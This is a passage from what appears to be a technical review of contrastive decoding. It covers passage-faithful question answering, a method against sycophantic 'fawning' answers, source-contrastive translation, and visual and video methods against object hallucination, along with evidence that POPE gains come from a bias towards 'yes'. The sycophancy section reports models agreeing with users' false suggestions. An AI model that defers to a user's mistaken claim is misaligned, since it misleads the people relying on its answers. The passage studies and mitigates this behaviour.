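Removing a passage usually means changing the instruction too, since "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, separated the two effects by changing one part of the prompt at a time. They replaced the passage with one from another example, or replaced the instruction with its opposite: "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage".

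They tried both changes on 200 questions, once with an altered passage from NQ-Swap and once with the original. For every token the model had written, they measured how far its log-probability dropped. The table gives the median across six models.

| Part replaced | Drop with altered passage | Drop with original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Instruction | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The passage matters far more than the instruction. A drop of 7.2 in log-probability divides the probability by more than 1,000, while a drop of 0.37 divides it by about 1.4. But the instruction's effect depends more on whether memory and passage conflict. On the original passages it falls by 59%, compared with 31% for the passage's effect, because it makes little difference which source the model is told to use when both give the same answer.

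Lee, Park and Lim concluded that a decoder could contrast the instruction strongly without doing much harm on ordinary passages. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes three predictions at each token and scores it by

log p + λ_I (log p − log p_I) + λ_P (log p − log p_P)

where p comes from the full prompt, p_I from the prompt with the opposite instruction, and p_P from the prompt with another passage. They set λ_I to 1 and λ_P to 0.5 for every model and test, after trying a range of values on separate questions.

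The six models were four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all instruction-tuned. Two of the five benchmarks, NQ-Swap and FaithEval, use counterfactual passages, which contradict the real-world answer. The other three use ordinary passages: SQuAD, HotpotQA and NQ-Swap with its original passages. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test scored by accuracy, and the rest are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. All methods sampled their answers.

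| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Correct ordinary answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | – |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 7.1% |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 2.8% |
| Passage contrast only | 66.1 | 74.4 | 5.0% |
| Instruction contrast only | 66.0 | 74.7 | 5.3% |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.7% |

On counterfactual passages, the factorized method gained 7.2 points over sampling (before rounding), nearly as much as context-aware decoding. On ordinary passages, it changed about half as many answers from right to wrong as context-aware decoding did. One question asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, and the passage read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Context-aware decoding changed the correct answer to "Zooey Rice", while the factorized method kept the actress's name.

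The gain of 0.8 points on ordinary passages is less convincing because it depends on one model. Mistral 7B improved by 7.0 points and Qwen3 4B by 1.4, but the other four models lost between 0.2 and 1.7. Without Mistral, the models lost about 0.4 points on average. Mistral tends to answer in full sentences, and the method cut its average answer from 10.4 tokens to 7.5, which raises F1 even if the facts stay the same. On Qwen3 32B, a larger model that Lee and colleagues tested separately, counterfactual scores rose from 62.2 to 70.3 and ordinary scores fell from 82.3 to 80.1.

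So the method reduces the loss from following the passage but does not eliminate it. Some of the benefit comes from giving each contrast its own strength. With one shared strength, the counterfactual score was slightly higher, at 67.8, but the ordinary score dropped to 74.4.

The method takes about 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues also tried a faster alternative, telling the models to use only the passage, even if it contradicted their prior knowledge. This raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3 without any contrast. Adding factorized decoding to the stricter instruction raised it to 66.8, so the instruction alone produced only part of the gain.

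They also ran Tao and Agrawal's method on the six models. It scored within about 0.3 points of plain sampling on both kinds of passage, so it made little difference.

### A faithful answer can be false

Every gain on NQ-Swap means the model gives more answers that are false in the real world. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an altered passage states that Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered Gwendoline Christie. Factorized decoding changed the answer to Paige O'Hara, which counts as a correction on the benchmark.

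Lee and colleagues found that the method gained 10.3 points on the NQ-Swap questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage, compared with 6.7 on the others. NQ-Swap counts an answer as correct when it follows the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. Following the passage is useful when it reports a recent change or a company's own records, but harmful when the passage is wrong.

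Huang gives the example of a passage with a wrong date. The date may be exactly the token whose probability falls most when the passage is removed, so the contrast favours it. Suppose a passage misprints the year the *Titanic* sank as 1913:

| Year | With passage | Without passage | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score with AdaCAD (λ = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
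| 1913 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 3.31 | 0.92 |

In this invented case, the model would not have repeated the misprint under greedy decoding, but both methods make it do so. AdaCAD makes the error because the misprint creates the disagreement that raises λ. The divergence measures only how much the passage changes the prediction, so it can't show which source is right.

Tao and Agrawal measured this effect by writing passages with a wrong but similar fact, such as a nearby year, and counting only the true answer as correct. Llama 3.1 8B got 60.4% of the questions right without a passage and 36.2% with the misleading one. Its score fell further to 31.4% with AdaCAD and 11.4% with context-aware decoding. The two other models they tested also scored lowest, or close to lowest, with a fixed contrast. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, context-aware decoding still cut the 8B model's score from 51.3% to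 32.5%.

The test is a little unfair, because a model that repeated the wrong year was following the prompt's instruction to answer "using only the references above". But people who ask a search-based chatbot a question usually want the true answer, and rarely know whether the retrieved page is reliable.

Tao and Agrawal report that their method reached 66.0% on these passages, slightly better than using no passage at all. That figure is doubtful, because their appendix tests different thresholds on the same kind of passage and the settings they chose score only 30.0%.

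Lee and colleagues advise users to check passages retrieved from sources they don't control before using factorized decoding. Huang recommends testing these methods on correct passages, misleading ones and ones that omit the answer. Lee and colleagues did test passages that omit the answer, with an instruction to reply "unknown" in such cases. The share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% with sampling to 50.0% with their method, so giving the prompt more weight can also help a model avoid answering when the passage lacks the answer.

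### Subtracting a misleading prompt

Sometimes the false information comes from the user, and then the subtraction has to run the other way. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied models that agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, a tendency usually called sycophancy. Their method has the model rewrite the user's prompt in neutral terms, and then scores each token by

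(1 + λ) log p(w | neutral prompt) − λ log p(w | original prompt)

with λ at 1 and a plausibility mask of μ = 0.2. Context-aware decoding amplifies what the extra text adds, while this method removes it.

The models had to say whether film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp were positive or negative. Some prompts added a wrong opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive". Others referred to invented details in the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

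| Model and test | Plain question | Misleading prompt | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB, wrong opinion | 93.30 | 35.95 | 91.80 |
| Llama 2 7B, Yelp, invented details | 97.25 | 57.10 | 76.65 |
| Llama 3 70B, IMDB, wrong opinion | 94.85 | 94.15 | 94.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, IMDB, invented details | 94.85 | 87.30 | 85.60 |

Most of the recovery on Llama 2 probably comes from rewriting the prompt. For the Yelp test in the second row, Shangguan and colleagues also ran the neutral prompt without contrast. It scored 75.55%, so the subtraction added only 1.1 of the 19.6 points. The larger, newer model was much harder to mislead even without the contrast, which made it slightly worse on the invented IMDB details.

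They also tested TruthfulQA by adding a false answer to each question. On Mistral 7B, this lowered MC1 from 52.1 to 40.1, and the contrast raised it to 57.5, higher than with the plain question. But the subtracted prompt contains a false answer, presumably one of those the test lists, so subtracting it lowers that answer's score and makes the question easier. The mask can also affect these scores, as it does for DoLa.

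A more basic difficulty is that the misleading prompts always contradicted the correct answer. If a user says they are "pretty sure" a review is positive, and they are right, the formula penalises the correct answer because the user suggested it. The method would need to tell good suggestions from bad ones before it could safely run on every prompt.

### Translation

In translation the source text is the only authority, so a faithful output is also a correct one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, reasoned that a hallucinated translation has little to do with its source and should be about as probable after any other sentence. Source-contrastive decoding therefore gives the model a random sentence X′ as well as the real one, X, and looks for the translation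 with the highest total of

log( p(w | X) − λ p(w | X′) )

This method subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, which removes one fault of plain contrastive decoding. The difference can never exceed p(w | X), so a token with a tiny probability, like "NetMessage", can't get a high score from an enormous ratio. A valid token can still score below a less probable one. With the paper's strength of 0.7 and the earlier probabilities, Paris would score 0.80 − 0.665 = 0.135 and Lyon 0.15 − 0.007 = 0.143.

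Language-contrastive decoding aims to prevent output in the wrong language. It makes a second prediction from the same source sentence, but with a different target-language marker, and subtracts that prediction at a strength of 0.1. Sennrich and colleagues subtracted predictions for English and for the source language, the two most common wrong output languages.

The tests covered two small translation models in 57 directions, most of them between languages with little training data, such as Pashto and Zulu. The table gives the results for one of the models, M2M-100, which has 418 million parameters. chrF2 measures the overlap in characters with a human translation, and a score below 10 for a sentence served as a rough sign of hallucination.

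| Measure | Beam search | With source contrast | With both contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with chrF2 below 10 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sentences with repetitive hallucinations | 9.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Average chrF2, all directions | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Average chrF2, English with German or French | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| Sentences wrongly in English, out of 57,684 | 260 | 375 | 88 |

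The failures fell sharply. The measure also counts translations into the wrong language, but so few sentences remained below the cut-off that the result is hard to dismiss. Source contrast alone produced more unwanted English, perhaps because it penalised words in the target language that were probable whatever the source sentence. Adding the language contrast brought unwanted English below its level with neither contrast.

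In translation between English and German or French, the share of sentences below the cut-off was already 0.0%, so the contrast had nothing to fix and slightly lowered quality. The score on spBLEU, which measures matching word pieces, fell from 37.2 to 36.1. Sennrich and colleagues suggest that future methods could vary the strength of the contrast between languages or switch it off where a model already translates well.

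## How is contrastive decoding applied to images, and what gains were reported?

A model's description of a picture should agree with the picture, just as a translation should agree with its source sentence. Object hallucination is the mistake of mentioning an object that the picture doesn't show. Since 2023, several teams have tried to reduce it by corrupting part of the model's input and subtracting the resulting prediction from the normal one.

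### The language prior

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the image into tokens, which the language model takes as input along with the prompt.

The common explanation for object hallucination is that the model relies too much on its *language prior*, its expectation of which words go together regardless of the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues found early evidence for this in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions a captioning system's errors resembled. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork. The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked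 "fork" first. Systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that matched the text-only model's predictions.

The mix of objects in the training pictures matters too. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied four models on MSCOCO, a widely used photo collection. About half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

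Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, give the example of a photo of a black banana among other fruit, to which they added more and more random noise. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. A prediction from the noisy photo therefore shows roughly what the model would predict if it made little use of the image.

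### Three ways to spoil the input

The image methods share one formula, the weighted form of contrastive decoding:

(1 + λ) log p(w | image, prompt) − λ log p(w | spoiled input)

Suppose the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.50 with the clear photo and 0.80 with the noisy one, and gives "black" 0.40 with the clear photo and 0.05 with the noisy one. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.50²/0.80 = 0.31 for "yellow" and 0.40²/0.05 = 3.2 for "black", so the model correctly answers "black".

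Visual contrastive decoding, the method of Leng and colleagues, adds noise to the image and sets λ to 1. They warn that predictions from a noisy image still follow grammar and common sense, so penalising everything those predictions favour could "inaccurately punish these valid outputs and promote the generation of implausible tokens". They therefore add the plausibility mask, with μ at 0.1. As with text, the mask removes implausible tokens but doesn't protect a valid token from a close rival.

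Instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading sentence, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, designed it for models like InstructBLIP, in which a small module selects image features according to the instruction, so the misleading sentence changes what the language model receives from the picture. When the sentence was added, InstructBLIP more often mentioned people, forks and dining tables that weren't there. Even prefixes meant to make the model more confident increased hallucination. Wang and colleagues print the formula without the 1 + λ, so the same λ gives a stronger subtraction relative to the normal prediction. They give a similar warning about valid tokens and use the same mask.

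Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Introspective Decoding* that adding noise to the image and giving the model a misleading instruction are both too crude. They found that the right answer usually remains the most likely one after either change, so subtracting the resulting prediction does little to promote it. When asked to describe a picture, models also tend to refuse the misleading instruction, and a refusal reveals little about which objects they would invent.

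Self-introspective decoding (SID) spoils the input inside the model. The first three layers process the whole image (the first five in InstructBLIP). SID then keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention from the latest token, and uses them to finish the second prediction. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, most of what remains is background. The early layers have already mixed in information from the whole image, so the second prediction's hallucinations should still suit the scene. Discarding every image token after the first layer made the hallucinations more random, while waiting until a late layer made the second prediction almost identical to the normal one.

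Dropping image tokens also saves time. On one set of questions, ordinary decoding took 494 seconds, SID 668 and the noise method 904.

### How the benchmarks count hallucinations

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, checks the objects in a written caption against 80 kinds of object that people have labelled in MSCOCO. It has two versions:

- CHAIR_s is the share of captions that mention at least one hallucinated object.
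- CHAIR_i is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, its CHAIR_s is 1 and its CHAIR_i is 0.33. Both measures ignore objects that the caption leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Li, Du and colleagues asked an early LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions got longer and CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

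They proposed POPE as a more stable test. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", six for each of 500 pictures, and the correct answer is "yes" for exactly half. The absent objects come from one of three sets:

- Random: any object that isn't in the picture.
- Popular: the objects that are most common in the collection.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture.

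The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that the model confirms). A model can get a fairly high F1 by answering "yes" to almost everything. An early version of LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and had an accuracy of 51% but an F1 of 67%.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark of perception and reasoning, with questions written by hand to avoid overlap with training data. It has 14 subtasks with yes-or-no answers, each worth 200 points, for a total of 2,800 (*MM-LIMA*, 2023). Papers on hallucination often report only the subtasks on existence, count, position and colour, which are worth 800 points together.

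### The original gains

Leng and colleagues tested three models from 2023, all now obsolete. The table gives the models' accuracy on the MSCOCO part of POPE, without and with visual contrastive decoding.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3 → 87.7 | 81.9 → 85.4 | 79.0 → 80.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 84.7 → 88.6 | 84.1 → 87.1 | 82.3 → 84.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 80.7 → 84.5 | 78.2 → 81.5 | 75.8 → 79.6 |

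The baseline in this table is direct sampling, not greedy decoding, and the difference matters for yes-or-no questions. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding is always right, but sampling is wrong one time in five. The paper's supplement includes a greedy comparison for LLaVA-1.5 on the random questions. Greedy decoding alone scored 87.1%, and adding the contrast raised this to 88.5%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 over direct sampling.

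Higher accuracy also didn't always mean fewer hallucinations. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but its precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. These figures imply that its rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects rose from about 15% to 22%. Its accuracy still improved because it correctly answered "yes" for more of the objects that were present. InstructBLIP did hallucinate less, with its false "yes" rate falling from about 27% to 20%.

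With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5's score on the four MME subtasks rose from 565 to 605, although the baseline varied by about 33 points between runs. The mask seems to have mattered more than the strength of the subtraction. The score stayed between 578 and 592 as the subtraction strength, λ, went from 0.25 to 1, but it rose from 577 to 635 as the mask parameter, μ, went from 0 to 0.5.

Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, grade open-ended descriptions for accuracy on a ten-point scale. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 3.2 with direct sampling to 4.2 with contrastive decoding, and Qwen-VL's rose from 4.8 to 6.7. The descriptions also scored higher for detail, so the accuracy gains didn't come from saying less.

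Wang and colleagues report that instruction contrastive decoding raised InstructBLIP's adversarial accuracy from 75.8% to 80.9%, slightly above the noise method's 79.6%. Their baseline figures are identical to Leng and colleagues' direct-sampling figures, so this gain has the same weakness. On the four MME subtasks, they report 338 points for the plain model, 367 with noise and 427 with the misleading instruction. But Leng and colleagues reported 448 points for the noise method on the same model, which would put it ahead of the misleading instruction.

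Huo and colleagues reported results for both sampling and greedy decoding. The results for LLaVA-1.5 are below, with POPE accuracy averaged over three image collections. Lower CHAIR scores are better.

| Measure (%) | Sampling | Sampling with SID | Greedy | Greedy with SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random | 84.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| POPE, adversarial | 76.0 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 83.2 |
| CHAIR_s | 51.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
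| CHAIR_i | 16.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 12.2 |

On the random questions, switching from sampling to greedy decoding helped almost as much as SID did. On the adversarial questions, SID still added about four points to greedy decoding, which fits the idea that it targets objects suggested by the scene. SID also improved the CHAIR results under both kinds of decoding, but 44% of the captions still contained at least one hallucinated object. In a separate test of detailed descriptions, SID's descriptions were slightly shorter than sampled ones, which may explain a little of the improvement.

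### Which distortion works best?

Noise was the first distortion researchers tried. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compares it with three others: removing the image, shrinking it to 1/32 of its width and height and enlarging it again, and using an image editor to insert the object the question asks about. The paper tests three models on the three POPE sets and MME, which gives 12 settings. The table shows accuracy in three of these settings and the overall average.

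| Subtracted prediction | InstructBLIP, POPE adversarial | LLaVA-1.5, POPE random | LLaVA-1.5, MME | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Noise | 77.9 | 86.3 | 73.3 | 81.0 |
| No image | 80.2 | 87.1 | 73.2 | 82.1 |
| Shrunken image | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| Edited image | 82.9 | 83.2 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.4 | 83.3 |

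None of the four distortions was best everywhere, and noise had the lowest average. The differences between them are small compared with the effect of the choice of baseline. LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.2% without contrast, very close to the earlier paper's direct-sampling result and well below its greedy one, so these gains were probably also measured against sampling.

Every distortion turned some right answers into wrong ones. Noise and shrinking did this most often in the tests on InstructBLIP. Lee, Tsai and Chiu suggest that predictions from these images still resemble the normal ones, so the subtraction is more likely to penalise a correct answer. (The noise in practice must have been milder than the formula printed by Leng and colleagues implies. With their stated settings, 500 steps would leave nothing of the picture.)

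The image editor inserts whatever object the question mentions, so the model answers "yes" to almost every edited picture, whether or not the object was there originally. Subtracting this prediction pushes nearly every answer towards "no". That would help InstructBLIP, which answered "yes" to 69% of the adversarial questions in the original POPE tests, but would do little for LLaVA-1.5, which more often misses objects that are present. The gain may therefore come more from correcting a bias towards "yes" than from better use of the picture.

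The distortions corrected answers to largely different questions, so Lee, Tsai and Chiu combined them. They gave more weight to distorted predictions with higher entropy, on the theory that an uncertain model is more likely to hallucinate. The weighted combination raised the average by 0.9 points over shrinking alone, but it requires five predictions per token and an image editor. The sign of the correction is reversed in their printed formula, presumably by mistake, since the formula as printed would move the answer towards the distorted predictions.

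### Choosing what to hide in a video

Xiao and Zhou (2026), in *MACD*, select what to remove by measuring which parts of a video the model depends on. Their method has five steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the video and tracks them from frame to frame.
2. Each object and each frame gets a mask with an adjustable strength, which starts at 0.75.
3. The model reads the masked video and tries to predict the words of the user's question. The method adjusts the strengths to make this prediction as bad as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
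4. It rounds each strength to 0, 0.75 or 1, so that the parts that mattered most disappear.
5. The model answers the question using the shared formula, with the masked video as the spoiled input.

The third step uses the question because the correct answer is unknown at that point and the model's first answer may contain a hallucination.

The tests covered six models from the Qwen and InternVL families. The table gives the accuracy of three of them on EventHallusion, which tests whether a model invents events in a video.

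| Model | Default decoding | Noise method | SID | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 | 55 | 38 | 61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35 | 37 | 42 | 61 |

The older methods sometimes greatly lowered scores on tests of general video understanding. On Perception Test, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 63% to 34% with noise and to 35% with SID, but rose to 70% with MACD.

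The choice of what to hide seems to matter. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MACD reached 71% on EventHallusion, but with fixed mask strengths it scored 61%, about the same as default decoding. In a video version of POPE, MACD cut false "yes" answers about absent objects from 40% to 17%, while recall fell from 96% to 90%. That is much closer to a real reduction in hallucination than LLaVA-1.5's result with noise.

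Xiao and Zhou chose λ and μ separately for each benchmark on held-out data, and the best values differed widely. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best values were λ = 2.6 and μ = 0.0036 on EventHallusion, but λ = 1.0 and μ = 0.5 on MVBench, another video test. Raising μ from 0.0036 to 0.006 cut accuracy on EventHallusion from 61% to 54%, although they describe the method as insensitive to small changes. They also report 62% accuracy on Perception Test at μ = 1.2, a threshold that no token could pass. The method also depends on the object detector, which can miss things without clear outlines, such as smoke, liquids or changes in lighting.

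## Do the gains on images come from removing hallucinations?

Leng and colleagues expected a model to hallucinate more when given a noisy image, so that subtracting its prediction for that image from its normal prediction would remove hallucinations. A higher benchmark score doesn't show that this happened. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, looked for other causes of the gains on POPE and concluded that the gains had nothing to do with removing hallucinations. A second study, from July 2026, reached the same conclusion after measuring the correction inside the model. Both rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, but the second also tests captions from two models released in 2025.

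### More "yes" answers

Yin and colleagues started from greedy decoding, which avoids the weak sampling baselines of the original papers. On POPE's random questions about COCO photos, visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, nearly matching the greedy result that Leng and colleagues had reported. But the share of "yes" answers also rose, from 39.2% to 46.4%. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, a similar shift toward "yes", from 54.0% to 63.3% of answers, lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

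The hallucination rate follows from these figures because "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. If a is the accuracy and y the share of "yes" answers, the model says "yes" to a + y − 0.5 of the objects that are present and to y − a + 0.5 of those that are absent, which is the hallucination rate. The last two columns of the table show these two shares, and all figures in the table are percentages.

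| Questions and decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO random, visual contrast | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO adversarial, greedy | 83.6 | 42.6 | 76.2 | 9.0 |
| COCO adversarial, visual contrast | 81.9 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 21.2 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
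| GQA adversarial, visual contrast | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

LLaVA hallucinated more with the contrast in all three tests. On the COCO random questions, it said "yes" to nearly four times as many absent objects. Accuracy on those questions improved only because LLaVA had been missing about a quarter of the objects that were present, and the extra "yes" answers caught some of them. Averaged over COCO's random, popular and adversarial questions, the contrast raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. SID had a milder version of the same effect, with 42.3% "yes" answers on COCO random and 57.8% on GQA adversarial.

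LLaVA answered "yes" to 28.2% of the random questions when given only the noisy COCO photos, compared with its usual 39.2%. Noise mostly hides objects from the model rather than making it report ones that aren't there. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA counted four uncut fruits in a clear photo, then three, two and none as they added noise.

A yes-or-no question has only two answers that matter, so the contrastive formula reduces to a single number, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If this margin is m with the clear image and m* with the noisy one, the contrast changes it to

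m + λ(m − m*)

Suppose the margin is −0.5 with the clear photo, which gives "yes" a probability of 38%, and −2 with the noisy one, which gives it 12%. At λ = 1 the new margin is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which raises the probability of "yes" to 73%. The calculation is the same whether or not the object is in the picture.

### Sham methods that score as well

If a push towards "yes" is enough to raise the score, a method that does nothing else should do equally well. Yin and colleagues built two such methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. Neither can distinguish a hallucination from a correct answer. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO photos under greedy decoding.

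| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Visual contrast | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

Forcing "yes" in close cases beat visual contrast on all three sets, and also on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. Both methods fail on the GQA adversarial questions, where LLaVA already says "yes" too often. Forcing "yes" cut accuracy there from 80.9% to 76.4%. The two methods share losses as well as gains, which is better evidence of a common cause than shared gains alone.

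The third sham is the plausibility mask without any subtraction. It can't change greedy decoding, so Yin and colleagues tested it with sampling. In their example, LLaVA correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, and gives "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. With μ at 0.1, the threshold is 9.1%, so the mask removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, where every contrastive method includes the mask:

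| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Mask alone | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Visual contrast | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Instruction contrast | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
| SID | 84.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

On the popular and adversarial questions, the mask alone came within 0.1 points of the best contrastive method. On the random questions, it closed 1.6 points of a 5.6-point gap. Yin and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the mask as turning sampling into greedy search, because the model still samples whenever the likelier answer has a probability below about 0.91. Switching to greedy decoding alone would have worked much better than any of the contrastive methods.

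The mask accounts for less of the gain on COCO. On the random questions, the mask raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while visual contrast raised it to 87.8%. The remaining 2.4 points probably come from the push towards "yes" again, because LLaVA answers "yes" too rarely on that set.

Outside POPE, the contrast mostly made results worse. When Yin and colleagues added visual contrast to LLaVA with greedy decoding, its score fell from 1,475 to 1,390 on the perception part of MME and from 350 to 295 on the cognition part. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with visual contrast and to 24.9% with SID. With sampling, the mask alone lowered that share slightly, from 23.2% to 22.4%, but visual contrast raised it to 25.8%.

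### Does the correction depend on the hallucination?

The shams don't prove that visual contrast makes no use of the picture, because two methods can get the same score in different ways. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They reasoned that a correction that removes hallucinations has to treat hallucinated answers differently from correct ones.

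They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photos and kept the 3,710 that it answered with "yes", of which 257 were hallucinations. For each question, they computed how far visual contrast shifted the margin between "yes" and "no", then ranked the questions with the largest shifts toward "no" at the top. A useful correction would put the hallucinations near the top. The ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

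Visual contrast scored 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.55. It also pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". The two other methods did somewhat better (the size of each push is in log-odds, the same units as the margin):

| Method | Ranking score | Average push on hallucinations | Average push on correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
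| Visual contrast | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction contrast | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

SID ranks the answers better than chance because it pushes hallucinations towards "yes" less strongly than it pushes correct answers, but it still pushes them the wrong way. Instruction contrast pushes hallucinations in the right direction on average, but a push of −0.17 would rarely overturn one of these "yes" answers, which had a median margin of 3.16.

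A score near 0.5 might also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a real effect. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell from the model's internal numbers whether the object is present. This correction scored 0.885 on the same test. When they added a weak version of it to the visual contrast correction, the test detected it at a strength of 0.15, about a twenty-fourth of the average size of the contrast.

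The probes also show that the model has the information it would need. From layer 8 of 32, a probe could identify whether the object was present, with a score of 0.958 on the same scale. From layer 12, another could recognise hallucinated answers. The push from visual contrast was close to zero up to layer 12, peaked at layer 19 and then mostly disappeared in later layers, leaving the +3.32 in the table. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that the late peak proves little by itself, because a model can carry information from early layers to later ones.

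Their explanation is that the spoiled prediction also contains information about whether the object is there, so subtracting that prediction cancels the information. This fits instruction contrast well because its second prediction uses the intact image, and a probe could still detect whether the object was present with a score of 0.940. The explanation is weaker for visual contrast, where noise had reduced the score to 0.777.

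### One number for every question

The ranking test leaves out the questions that LLaVA answered "no", which are the only ones where a push towards "yes" can help. Bendre and colleagues therefore ran another test on all 9,000 questions, replacing the correction with a constant added to every margin.

| Correction to the margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 85.49 |
| Visual contrast | 85.04 |
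| SID | 85.89 |
| Visual contrast's own average, +1.23 | 86.48 |
| Best constant, +0.84 | 86.86 |

Adding 0.84 has the same effect as answering "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" a probability above about 30%. Bendre and colleagues picked this constant on the same questions they used to score it, which gives it a small advantage. Using visual contrast's own average push as the constant is a fairer test, because it removes only the differences between questions. Any information about the picture would have to be in those differences, yet removing them improved accuracy by 1.4 points. The same change raised accuracy by half a point for SID and lowered it by about a tenth of a point for instruction contrast.

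### Captions

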